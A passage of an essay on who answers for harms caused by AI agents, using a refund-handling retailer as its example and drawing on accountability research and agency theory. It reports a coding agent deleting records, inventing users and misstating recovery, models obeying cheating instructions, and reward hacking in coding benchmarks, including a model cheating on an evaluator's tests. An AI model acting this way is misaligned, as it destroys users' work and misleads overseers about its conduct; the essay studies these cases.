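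Liu and Xu note that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition and describe it as closer to a philosophy of control than a specific theory. Both conditions can also be met to different degrees. An AI agent may respond correctly to the reasons in 97 of 100 test claims, and somebody has to decide whether that counts as tracking. Even if the agent passes the test, it may not have responded to the right reasons in the case of the kettle.

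### How models differ from people

The comparisons with employees and dogs face three serious objections. One is that we understand other people through a psychology we share with them. A manager who has been tired and bored herself can guess when a clerk will make mistakes. A model may handle a difficult claim well and then misjudge an easy one because of an irrelevant sentence, and the manager could not have predicted this from her own experience. People share less with dogs, but have lived with them long enough to know most of the ways dogs cause harm.

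This objection shows that the retailer needs another source of knowledge, such as tests and records of past failures, but not that the source has to be the internal processing. Matthias himself notes that people can't look into one another's heads, so they use introductions, examinations and psychological tests.

Another objection is that employees can give reasons and suffer sanctions. A clerk may take care because she wants to keep her job, and if she refuses a claim out of spite, she takes some of the blame herself. Sparrow observed that a human who did what an autonomous weapon might do would face a war crimes charge. The AI agent can't take a share of the blame in this way, but that doesn't remove the retailer's share. Nobody can sanction a four-year-old the way a court sanctions an adult, so parents have to be more careful. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks similarly argue that, if an AI system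 isn't a moral agent, a young child is a better comparison than an adult.

The objection about foresight is harder to answer. A dog owner knows that dogs bite, even if she can't predict when, but a retailer may be unable to foresee even what kind of mistake its AI agent will make. The retailer then doesn't know what to test for, and its earlier choice may have been reasonable. In such cases, we can't use the comparisons with dogs and employees to show that anyone is to blame.

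### Whether machines face a double standard

Some philosophers deny that people are as transparent as the first objection assumes. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A judge who explains a prison sentence gives her reasons, but she doesn't describe the processes in her brain, and she may be wrong about what influenced her. Zerilli and colleagues think an AI system should explain itself at the same level, for instance by showing which factors counted most or what would have changed the decision.

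In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) makes a similar point about science. When scientists sort images by hand, nothing guarantees that they use only the relevant features, yet other scientists can have good grounds for trusting them. The double standard may also have a psychological cause. Young (2022) reports on research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think that people ask more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

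In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill breaks the argument into two premises to oppose it. The first premise is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers. The second is that, if they are, it is a mistake to worry that AI systems should be more transparent.

Whether AI systems are as transparent as people depends partly on how well their stated reasons predict what they do next. If a retailer's clerk says she refused a claim because it had no photograph, she will probably approve it when the customer sends one. The retailer can check an AI agent's reasons in the same way. The evidence on models is mixed. The reasoning models that Chen and colleagues tested often failed to mention a hint that had changed their answer. People also leave out influences on their decisions, so people and models have to be compared on each task.

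Even if people and models were equally opaque, there could be grounds for asking more of models. Developers decide how to build a model, whereas nobody designs a clerk's brain. Many retailers can also use the same model to decide claims. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some officials affect millions of people too, and that the standard should depend on the stakes rather than on who decides. This reasonably answers the point about numbers, but it overlooks how errors are distributed. A thousand clerks will tend to make different mistakes, and one may notice another's, but a single model can make the same mistake at every retailer that uses it.

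In medicine, Alex John London (2019) defended the use of accurate but opaque systems by comparing them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium treats mood disorders is still uncertain. Trials had shown that the drugs helped. London concluded that careful testing can matter more than explaining the mechanism. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* also recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want may be impossible to extract.

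Good average outcomes are not enough for a customer whose claim has failed. She wants to know what to dispute, and she can't learn from a 3 per cent error rate whether the AI agent misread the delivery date. The retailer could run a second program to explain the decision afterwards, but in *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu report the criticism that such programs merely rationalise decisions. An employee who looks at the claim again and gives her own reasons would often help the customer more, though those reasons would justify the new decision without explaining the old one.

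### What opacity still costs

Control of internal processing is often unrealistic, but that alone doesn't settle who is responsible. It supports premise 3, and someone who also accepts premises 1 and 2 will conclude that nobody is. The drunk driver, the dog owner and the careless factory managers are counterexamples, because they are responsible without controlling any internal processing. In many cases, then, responsibility doesn't require internal control, though opacity may still be harmful.

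In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a well-known example from pneumonia research in the 1990s. A system that used readable rules learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals often sent these patients straight to intensive care, but using the rule to decide who could go home would have endangered them. The researchers found the problem by reading the rule. A neural network predicted deaths more accurately, but they decided it was too risky to use because it might have learned the same pattern and others that they couldn't see.

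Measuring how well the network predicted deaths in those records would not have revealed the danger, because the prediction was correct under the hospitals' existing practice. Outcome control could have exposed the danger later, after doctors had begun to send patients home. Someone can therefore be responsible for a harm even when the system's opacity denies her an easy way to prevent it.

### Three cases

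First, imagine a retailer that decides refunds with a short list of readable rules. A typing error makes the list refuse every claim that arrives more than 3 days after delivery, instead of 30. The manager could have found the error in a minute, but she didn't open the file for six months. She is clearly to blame. She could have controlled the processing but didn't, so "control" in premise 1 has to include unused abilities. But she would be equally to blame if the same error were hidden in an opaque model and she had ignored six months of complaints about it. In both cases, she is to blame because she neglected evidence that was easy to get.

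A second retailer cannot inspect its AI agent's internal processing, but it tests the agent well. Before using the agent, the manager picks 300 recent claims at random and has experienced employees decide them independently. The agent wrongly refuses none of them. She knows this doesn't prove the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 claims is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. She therefore plans for a rate of up to 1 per cent. With 10,000 claims a month, that could mean 100 wrong refusals, so she lets every customer appeal to an employee.

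When the AI agent refuses the kettle claim, the manager can explain why she chose the agent, what she tested and how the customer can appeal. The retailer is responsible for the refusal, because it accepted such errors in exchange for cheaper decisions. But the manager doesn't seem to deserve blame, any more than a careful manager would for a clerk's honest mistake. "Nobody is responsible" is true here only if it means that nobody is to blame.

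She should also notice that her test can miss errors that affect only a small group of customers. If 2 per cent of her customers write in Estonian, the sample probably contains about six of their claims. The AI agent could wrongly refuse 39 per cent of Estonian claims and still have a 5 per cent chance of getting all six right. If she knows that models often do worse in less common languages, she should test more of these claims or send them to employees, even if the overall result is good.

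In the third case, an AI agent closes a customer's account and cancels 200 euros of store credit because her surname matches the name of a discontinued toaster. Nobody could have foreseen this failure, because nobody had seen a model do this before and no reasonable test would have included it. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how victims of such harms can make sense of what happened to them, and gives attitudes like resentment an important role. This customer may resent what happened but be unable to find anyone who deserves her resentment.

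Whether the retailer could have foreseen the harm depends on how we describe the harm. Anyone could have predicted that an AI agent with the power to close accounts would sometimes close the wrong one, even though nobody could have predicted the confusion with a toaster. The description shouldn't be as general as "something will go wrong eventually", because everyone can foresee that, and every deployer would then be to blame for everything. A sensible test is whether the foreseeable danger called for a precaution that the deployer could reasonably have taken. The AI agent didn't need the power to close accounts to handle refunds, so the retailer should have withheld it and is to blame for not doing so.

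If the AI agent did need the power and the retailer had taken every reasonable precaution, nobody is to blame. Matthias compares such cases to the loss of a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, where society bears the cost because no person was at fault. The retailer can still restore the credit, and it should explain what happened as far as it can. It also now knows that this kind of failure is possible, so if it changes nothing and another customer loses her credit in the same way, it can no longer say that nobody could have foreseen it.

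## Whether accountability should match control in organisations

After a harm, people look for someone who deserves blame, and sometimes they find nobody. But an organisation has to decide beforehand who will answer for which results. That decision affects how people work, so the organisation can't base it only on who would deserve blame.

### The controllability principle

Management accounting, which supplies the figures that firms use to judge their own managers, has an old rule that firms should evaluate a manager only on what she controls (Fischer, Burkert and Schäffer, 2011, *Application of the controllability principle and managerial performance*). If head office negotiates a shop's rent, for example, it should leave the rent out when it judges the shop's manager.

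The rule seems fair, and there are also practical reasons for it. According to Goizueta Business School's *Managers' performance measures and their work behavior*, the accounting literature holds that measures managers can't control reduce their motivation and cause stress. The model of the shop assistant's commission adds a financial reason, since her employer has to pay her more to accept a risk.

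Whether accountability matches control depends on how strictly an employer defines "control". On the strict version of the principle, people answer only for what they control completely. The commission shops in Eisenhardt's study broke this version, because their assistants typically didn't choose the goods, prices or advertising and couldn't do anything about the local economy. Eisenhardt thought the shops accepted some dissatisfaction and staff turnover in exchange for greater motivation. The shops did comply with a looser version, which requires only that people can influence what they answer for, since an assistant influences whether a customer who walks in buys something. The strict version would rule out almost every measure of results, because hardly anyone controls a result completely.

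Workers' pay can also depend on things they can't control and aren't held accountable for. A sales assistant on commission earns less in a wet week, but she isn't accountable for the weather in Bovens's sense, because nobody asks her to explain it.

### When firms have reason to disregard it

A measure that an employee can't influence at all may still help her employer judge her fairly. Suppose that rain affects every shop in the centre, and that the owner of the volatile shop in the earlier model can see how far the neighbours' takings are above or below normal. Call this difference y. The assistant's result is now

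x = e + k·y + u

where e is her effort, k shows how strongly her sales move with the neighbours', and u is the luck that affects only her. The owner pays her a + b·(x − k·y), so he subtracts the part of her sales that the neighbours' takings predict. Her pay then depends only on e + u.

If the shared part accounts for three-quarters of the original variance of 2, the variance of u is 0.5. The best commission rises from 20 to 50 per cent, and the monthly surplus rises from 100 to 250 dollars, the same as if her shop had steady sales. The owner achieves this by basing her pay partly on the neighbours' sales, which she doesn't control. The controllability principle, read literally, forbids using those sales, even though doing so protects her from the luck that the principle is meant to exclude.

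In *The Controllability Principle in Responsibility Accounting*, Antle and Demski (1988) approached the principle in terms of information. In their view, an employer should ask whether a measure reveals something about the manager's actions that the other measures don't. The same test would help a retailer judge its head of customer service. If wrong refusals doubled in March at every retailer that uses the same model, the increase in her figures probably reflects a change to the model and reveals little about her work.

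A measure can also be useless for evaluating an employee even though she controls it. *A teaching note on the controllability "Principle" and performance measurement* gives the example of preparing items for later assembly, where measuring the preparation may show what the employee did without helping to evaluate her.

Firms often disregard the principle. Kenneth Merchant examined how and why they do so in a 1987 field study. *Noncontrollable factors in the performance evaluation of profit center managers* (1996) analysed large companies that counted uncontrollable factors when they evaluated and paid divisional managers. One good reason to count such factors is that people can prepare for events they can't prevent. A retailer can't stop a developer from replacing its model, but it can repeat its tests before switching to the new one. If the retailer's head of customer service never had to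 answer for what happens after a replacement, she would have less reason to order those tests.

People may also learn more from events that affect their pay. Zureich (2023), in *The (un)controllability principle*, argues that employees focused on their goals ignore information that seems irrelevant to those goals, such as how their peers perform. In his experiment, participants made better decisions when their pay depended on uncontrollable factors, even though this gave them weaker economic incentives. The benefit was larger when those factors were more informative. The experiment can't show whether the benefit would last through years of bonuses reduced by bad luck, but it does show that the motivational argument for the principle can fail.

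The evidence from working managers is harder to interpret. Fischer and colleagues described it as scarce in 2011. The Goizueta page reports a later survey of 432 managers, along with the argument that low controllability can have positive effects too. It is difficult to separate the effects of a measure from those of the job in such a survey, because firms tend to give broad measures to managers with broad jobs.

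To follow the principle, a firm has to decide what each person controls. *Superior-Subordinate Divergence in Controllability Judgments*, by Gay, Jackson and colleagues, reports four experiments showing that superiors and subordinates can judge this differently even when the actual degree of control is the same. With an AI agent, they have more to disagree about. If the agent wrongly refuses a customer's request, the head of customer service may blame the model, which she can't change, while her director may blame the instructions she wrote.

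### Aligning control and accountability for AI

Grote and colleagues (2026) make the most developed argument for matching accountability to control in AI, in the *Academy of Management Review*. They argue that control enables people to achieve good outcomes and accountability motivates them to do so. Someone who is accountable but lacks control wants to prevent harm but can't, and someone with control who isn't accountable may follow her own interests instead of preventing it. The two problems often occur together because people with control can pass accountability to people without control.

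They connect this to what they call autonomous adaptivity, which is roughly how far a system acts by itself and changes as it learns. As autonomous adaptivity increases, accountability for outcomes moves from the people who use the system to the people who build it, and finally to the builders' senior management.

| Autonomous adaptivity | Typical system | Who controls the outcomes | Who answers for them |
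|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Programmed rules, or a trained model with few parameters | Users, if they understand the system and make the final decision | Users |
| Medium | A trained model with many parameters that no longer changes | Developers in part; users in part at best | Developers |
| High | A deep neural network that keeps learning from new data | Developers in part, through testing, monitoring and limits on use | Developers, or their senior management if developers can't get enough control |

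At the first two levels, developers also answer for how the system functions, which includes giving users the explanations and means of correction they need. Users and developers are accountable only if they have actually been given the conditions for control. An employee who must follow the system's recommendation, or who gets into trouble for overriding it, doesn't have those conditions.

Conversely, accountability can determine how adaptive a system should be. Grote and colleagues describe teams that competed to build software that would let Amazon's assistant Alexa hold engaging conversations. The teams mostly used scripted rules instead of large language models, giving up some capability to keep the conversations socially acceptable. Similarly, a retailer could choose a readable list of refund rules so that a manager can answer for every refusal.

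A large language model fits awkwardly into the table. If its weights stay fixed during use, it belongs at the medium level, but it is also a deep neural network whose behaviour even its developer can't reliably predict. In the scheme, opacity and continual learning increase together, although a system can have either without the other.

The theory also assigns accountability for outcomes to the developer too readily in the refund case. Grote and colleagues use "users" mainly to mean people who work with a system, and an employee who receives the AI agent's decisions may have no influence over them. But her employer wrote the refund policy, connected the payment software and decided which claims need a second look. At the highest level, Grote and colleagues ask the senior managers of the user's organisation only to support monitoring and feedback. If the AI agent refuses valid claims because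 the retailer told it to keep costs down, the developer should not be the one to answer for those refusals.

### What senior managers control

At the top of an organisation, accountability goes to the people who know least about how the system works. Grote and colleagues define control over AI as influence, transparency and predictability. A chief executive can see less of how the system works than the engineers who report to her, and is less able to predict what it will do. If the engineers have too little control to answer for the system, she can hardly have enough by the same definition. Users and developers are to be held accountable only if someone has established that they have control, but this condition doesn't apply to senior management.

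By their own definition, the top level assigns accountability where control is weak. They argue that senior managers who have to answer for the system will be more motivated to fund proper testing, prepare the organisation for surprises and accept independent oversight. This is a sensible reason, but it is closer to Eisenhardt's explanation of commission than to the controllability principle.

Accountability and control match again if control is understood more broadly. The chief executive can't predict what the model will do with a particular claim, but she decides whether to release it, how long the tests last and whether engineers can delay a launch. Grote and colleagues have this kind of case in mind when they describe managers who push developers to the edge of their abilities to beat competitors. She can fairly answer for those decisions, and for the resulting harm to the extent that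 it came from a risk they allowed. That doesn't mean she should take the blame for every failure of a system that her company tested carefully, and the theory would be clearer if it separated the duty to explain from blame.

### Negotiating who answers for what

Grote and colleagues don't expect a company to allocate control and accountability well by itself. They recommend decentralised governance, in which developers, users and their managers agree on common rules and enforce them together, instead of each dealing separately with a dominant firm. They also want the parties to negotiate for joint gains, because a party that treats the negotiation as a contest will try to keep as much control and accept as little accountability as possible.

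A retailer and a developer could both gain from such an agreement. The retailer could send the developer its records of wrong refusals, and the developer could give the retailer a month's notice before changing the model. Each would give up a little freedom and become better able to answer for its own part. Grote and colleagues cite a project in which researchers and a public health agency built a tool for tracing Covid-19 contacts. After long consultation, the two groups chose a model that everyone could understand over one that was slightly more accurate but far more complex.

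Sharing information and trying to see the other side's point of view both help. One study in their review found that doctors engaged seriously with diagnostic AI only after they had used their own expertise to challenge its logic. In another, a personnel department mediated between data scientists who wanted employees' performance records for a hiring tool and the staff who had to supply them. The department explained the legal limits to the data scientists and set a new company-wide standard for performance evaluations so that the data would be usable.

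These examples involve parties who had reason to talk to each other. A small retailer that rents a model on standard terms can't negotiate, because the developer won't rewrite its contract for one customer. Grote and colleagues recognise that powerful parties often get their way, and mention Tesla's resistance to an American safety regulator that wanted to know how its Autopilot worked. They answer that a shared norm of accountability would make powerful parties more cooperative. That may be true, but powerful parties have reason to resist such a norm. Grote and colleagues suggest that regulators could help to build it.

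Customers don't take part in the agreement either. Grote and colleagues consider their interests only indirectly, assuming that better-aligned control will produce better outcomes for them. A retailer and a developer could agree on terms that suit them both while customers bear the consequences of wrong refusals. Joint accountability could also bring back Bovens's problem of many hands, so the agreement would have to name who answers the customer.

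Nobody has yet tested the theory as a whole. Grote and colleagues support its six propositions with earlier research and case studies, and call for others to test them. The earlier research is also less favourable to a strict match than they suggest. They cite a study in which people with more autonomy at work suffered less stress from being accountable. This supports giving control to people who are accountable, but it doesn't show that people should be accountable only for what they control, and Zureich's experiment suggests otherwise.

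### People who take the blame for machines

The clearest reason to match accountability to control is that people at the bottom of an organisation can otherwise be blamed for failures they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it.

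One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measured the aircraft's speed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode in which the crew had to fly by hand. The pilots didn't understand what was happening. One of them kept raising the nose, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea just over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

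The pilots were in control in one sense, because they had complete authority over the aircraft in those minutes, but they lacked the understanding they needed to use it. Because of automation, they also had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Designers automate a task because machines do it better than people, then rely on people to take over when the machine fails, which is usually when the task is hardest.

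The pilots did make mistakes, and other crews had coped with similar sensor failures. Elish's point still holds, because explaining the accident as pilot error leaves out the people who chose the sensors, designed the warnings and decided how much manual flying pilots should practise. Those people had more time and more information than the crew.

Organisations can create the same position deliberately by adding a person to approve an AI system's decisions. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the theory of computation to distinguish three such arrangements. They model the software as a program that sometimes pauses to ask a person a question. They call the question real only if different answers could lead the program to different results.

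Under "trivial monitoring", the human answers no real questions and can only stop the program. Under "endpoint action", the human answers one question, and that answer is the result. Under "involved interaction", the human answers questions repeatedly, with no limit fixed in advance. For refunds, an employee who could only halt a decision would be a trivial monitor. If the AI agent summarised the claim and she chose between a refund, a replacement and a refusal, she would be performing an endpoint action. If the agent also asked her whether the photograph showed a crack, and then what further evidence to request, this would be an involved interaction.

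The distinction helps expose approvals that are only for show, but it doesn't take into account how much time the reviewer has. By this definition, the hurried employee with 600 proposed refunds to review each hour answers 600 real questions, since any rejection would change the result.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a joint decision and attributing responsibility for it. When the software consults a person often, its intermediate steps become easier to follow, but it becomes harder to say whose contribution decided the result. "Unavoidable" seems too strong, because a retailer could log each question and answer. Still, the log wouldn't show how much the employee's answer depended on how the AI agent had described the photograph.

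They also cite research that casts doubt on human oversight as a safeguard. Adding a person can make people more willing to use an AI system but may make its decisions less accurate. Ben Green's 2022 review of oversight policies for government algorithms found that these policies generally leave serious flaws in place, while making the algorithms look legitimate and protecting agencies and vendors from accountability.

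In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) nevertheless want a named person for every consequential decision about AI, including the standing instructions that AI agents carry out. This could easily produce more crumple zones, so they attach conditions. The person must be senior and have real authority, and someone whose pay doesn't depend on the decision must be able to challenge it beforehand without being punished. They add that a written record makes a person answerable, but it makes her accountable only if it can lead to a correction or a sanction.

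When something goes wrong, Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge the decision rather than its outcome. The reviewers would check whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, admitted what was uncertain and answered warnings in writing. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. Reviewers who looked only at deaths would reward him.

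### Answering for the process or for the result

Psychologists have tested experimentally whether people decide better when they have to justify how they decided (process accountability) or when they have to answer for the result (outcome accountability). Early evidence favoured process accountability. In 1996 Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared the two and found that process accountability improved people's judgements, while outcome accountability did not.

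In their 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to make people think carefully and self-critically when they learn of it before they form an opinion. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and care more about the process than about a particular outcome. People should also not know the audience's views, because otherwise they may simply agree with them. Grote and colleagues cite the review's further finding that accountability reduces a bias only if people understand the bias and its effects. Telling an employee to answer for the AI agent's mistakes won't help her much if she doesn't know what kinds of mistake it makes.

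A longer experiment had more mixed results. Welton Chang and colleagues, including Tetlock, randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Accuracy meant how close their probabilities came to what happened. People who answered only for accuracy forecast better than those who answered only for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those who answered for reasoning shared knowledge that made other people more accurate. People who answered for both shared more than the accuracy group and forecast better than the reasoning group.

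The length of the tournament probably mattered. Forecasters made many predictions and could see how each turned out, so they could learn which ways of thinking worked. A person who makes one judgement in a laboratory can't learn this way, and outcome accountability may only make her anxious.

Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found no significant overall difference between outcome and process accountability. When they split the experiments by task complexity, outcome accountability did better on complex tasks by about half a standard deviation, and process accountability did better on simple tasks by almost a full standard deviation.

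This gives less support than it appears to for Ouchi's view that behaviour control suits only work whose steps are known. The simple group has only three experiments, and in one of them people generated ideas for a new product, which is closer to Ouchi's research laboratory than to his tin-can plant. A single forecasting tournament, counted in the complex group, supplied 422 of the participants. Results also varied a great deal within each group. The table of studies also seems to contain mistakes, since it lists one experiment with nobody in the process group.

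Accountability for outcomes can also encourage self-serving choices. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Marko Pitesa and Stefan Thau in which participants made simulated investments for someone else. Some choices were likely to earn the participant a profit but lose the other person's money. Participants who expected to explain the outcome they anticipated made more of these choices than those who expected to explain how they had decided.

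These results favour holding the head of customer service accountable for both outcomes and process. Her board could ask her every month for the rate of wrong refusals and how she chose her tests and instructions. The rate would show her whether those tests and instructions work, but if the board asked only for the rate, she might be tempted to count fewer refusals as wrong.

### Rules, examples and broad goals

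The experiments so far involve people who answer for their own decisions. A person who delegates to a machine can also decide how much to learn about its methods, and this affects how honest she is. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked participants to report ten private die rolls. They earned one cent per point reported, so an honest participant could expect about 35 cents and one who always reported a six would get 60.

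In the first study, with 597 participants, some people reported their die rolls themselves and the others had to delegate the reports to a machine. The researchers randomly assigned each person in the second group to one of three ways of instructing it. Those who gave rules stated which number the machine should report for each number rolled. Those who gave examples chose one of three sets of training data, in which the reports were always accurate, sometimes too high or always six. Those who gave a broad goal set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

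About 95 per cent of those who reported for themselves were honest. This fell to about 75 per cent when people delegated by writing rules, 50 per cent when they gave examples and 15 per cent when they set a broad goal. In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their rates of honesty were almost the same. The fall from 95 to 75 per cent surprised the researchers, because a person who writes a rule has to spell out the lie.

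The researchers attribute the rest of the decline to deniability. A participant who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell the machine to misreport a roll, so she can get the money without quite seeing herself as a cheat. The measure exaggerates the decline somewhat, because it counted anyone who set the dial one notch away from full accuracy as dishonest. The main pattern remained when the researchers changed the labels on the dial and when they compared the amounts reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. The stakes were only a few cents, so the rates may not apply to a manager with a large bonus at stake.

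Setting a broad goal is outcome control, and writing rules is behaviour control. A head of customer service would be unlikely to write a rule telling an AI agent to refuse valid claims from customers who seem unlikely to complain, but she might well tell it to reduce refund costs by a tenth. If the agent then started refusing those claims on its own, she could truthfully say that she neither chose the method nor knew about it. A strict controllability principle would therefore excuse her, and so reward her for leaving the instruction vague.

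Human staff sometimes prevent this by refusing. In a further study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and 975 others received them as human agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those meant for people and those meant for machines. When an instruction asked for full cheating, about half of the human agents reported honestly instead, although they would have earned more by obeying. Köbis and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 complied in 79 per cent of such cases, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 98 per cent. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

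Warnings reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the participant's own instructions, worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. Such a ban has to name the particular wrong, so someone must anticipate it. The head of customer service could add to her cost target that the AI agent must never refuse a claim the policy covers. If she leaves that sentence out, her board can ask her why, whatever she knew about the model.

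## How outcome control fails

A head of customer service who tells an AI agent to cut refund costs by a tenth sets a result and leaves the method open. To steer the agent this way, she must specify the result she wants, measure it, measure it early enough to act, and correct it when it is bad. Employers struggle with all four conditions even when people do the work. AI systems often make them harder to meet, partly because training pushes a model strongly towards whatever result is scored.

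### Instructions without a result

Some instructions don't specify a result. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) draws a test from a Google DeepMind framework on delegation. If nobody can formally specify the expected outcome, the instruction gives the AI agent a licence rather than a task. "Record a 40-euro refund on this order and change nothing else" is a task, because software can compare the records before and after. "Sort out this customer's problem" is a licence, because a refund, a replacement, a discount code or a polite refusal might each count as sorting it out.

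Huang gives the example of an investor who was building software with Replit's AI coding agent. He wrote his main constraints in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, invented 4,000 users to cover the damage and wrongly told him that he could not get the data back. In Huang's analysis, the investor had authorised a piece of work, but the agent carried it out in many small steps that each looked plausible and never triggered a hard stop.

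A fuller specification would have helped the investor only if it also covered what had to stay the same. Li, Ko and colleagues could include "no change to anyone else's records" in the end state of their refund tasks because they had built the simulated businesses and knew every record in them. In a working company, nobody can list everything an AI agent should leave alone.

Huang's test is too strict as a general rule for delegating work. A company that asks a lawyer whether to settle a dispute can't formally specify good advice either, and it relies on her training and professional duties to limit how she uses her discretion. But the test does show that if the head of customer service never stated a result, she has given up the right to complain that the AI agent missed it.

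### What the score leaves out

Suppose the retailer can say what it wants: quick decisions, satisfied customers and no wrong refusals. Its software records speed and complaints automatically. To count wrong refusals, an experienced employee would have to decide each claim again, so the retailer leaves them out of the score. The table compares two versions of the AI agent that training might produce.

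| | Careful version | Hasty version |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per claim | 60 | 20 |
| Complaints per 100 claims | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong refusals per 100 claims | 1 | 5 |

The hasty version draws fewer complaints because it words its refusals so firmly that many customers give up. If the score starts at 100 and loses one point for each second and ten points for each complaint per 100 claims, the careful version gets 10 and the hasty version gets 60. Training on this score would reinforce the hasty version's behaviour, even though it makes five times as many wrong refusals.

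*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a general economic account of this problem. It begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. When an agent has several tasks, the way she is paid affects how she divides her attention among them as well as how hard she works.

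The earlier model of the shop assistant's commission needs only a small change to show this. Give her a second task that the owner can't measure, such as advice that brings customers back. Let B₁ be the value to the owner of one more unit of effort on sales, and B₂ the value of one more unit of effort on advice. For each extra unit of effort on sales, she drops k units of effort on advice. The best share of the profit is then

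b = (B₁ − k·B₂) / (1 + r·c·s)

As before, r is her aversion to risk and s is the noise in her results, while c is how quickly extra effort on sales becomes burdensome once she has cut back on advice. The numerator, which was 1 in the single-task model, is now the value of the extra sales effort minus the value of the advice it displaces.

In the shop with steady sales, r·c·s was 1 and the best share was 50 per cent. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 1.5 and k is 0.5, the numerator falls to 0.25 and the best share to 12.5 per cent. If B₂ is 2, the best share is zero, and the owner should pay a flat salary even if he can measure sales perfectly.

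Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a contractor who remodels a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that he will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, that he minds only how much work he does and not how he divides it, and that the job is worthless if he ignores the unmeasured part. For a fixed fee, he divides his attention as the homeowner asks. If he gets a bonus for finishing on time, speed pays better than detail, so he puts all his attention into speed. The fixed fee is therefore best, even if he doesn't mind risk. Real contractors take some pride in their work and would not abandon all detail for a small bonus, but it is plausible that a bonus would shift their attention toward speed.

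The result applies to an AI agent more easily than the single-task model did because it doesn't depend on aversion to risk. With r at zero, the formula reduces to b = B₁ − k·B₂. Suppose each second saved on a claim is worth 1 cent to the retailer, but saving it means skipping checks that would have prevented 2 cents' worth of wrong refusals. Then b is −1 cent, and the retailer should not reward speed at all. Checking takes time and computation even if an AI agent doesn't find it tiresome, and training strengthens whichever behaviour scores better.

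The fixed fee has no exact equivalent in training, because a model in training learns from its scores. The nearest thing may be to use the developer's model as supplied, without training it further on the partial score. The retailer would then depend on tendencies the model already had from the developer's training, much as the homeowner depends on the contractor's willingness to do decent work without a bonus.

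Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. The retailer could score one AI agent on how quickly it looks up orders and sends confirmations, and pass doubtful claims to a second agent that it doesn't score on speed. The retailer could also spend money on measuring what it had left out. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that factories paying workers by the piece often monitor quality carefully too.

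### Scoring well without doing the work

An agent that neglects unmeasured work may still do the measured work properly, but in reward hacking the agent improves its score without doing that work properly. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. Similarly, the refund agent could reduce its complaints by no longer telling customers where to complain.

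The models in Chen and colleagues' 2025 study learned to exploit flawed scoring, but the researchers had deliberately chosen settings where the scoring was flawed. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in more ordinary programming work. They gave AI agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files to a whole operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together, as real use requires. Every leading agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but gaps remained between visible and hidden scores, and smaller models had larger gaps.

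Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of reward hacking, but some of it may be incompetence. A programmer can build parts that each work and, without cheating, fail to make them work together. Either explanation could account for the smaller models' larger gaps. Either way, a company that relies on the visible tests can't tell from a perfect score whether the software works.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) separates cheating from incompetence more cleanly. It plants a loophole in each of 89 coding tasks, so software can detect whether an AI agent used it and nobody has to judge the agent's intentions afterwards. But the paper also cites reports of leading models exploiting previously unknown weaknesses, which a planted loophole can't reveal.

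Cheating can make a model's abilities hard to measure. In June 2026 METR (2026), an outside evaluator of AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

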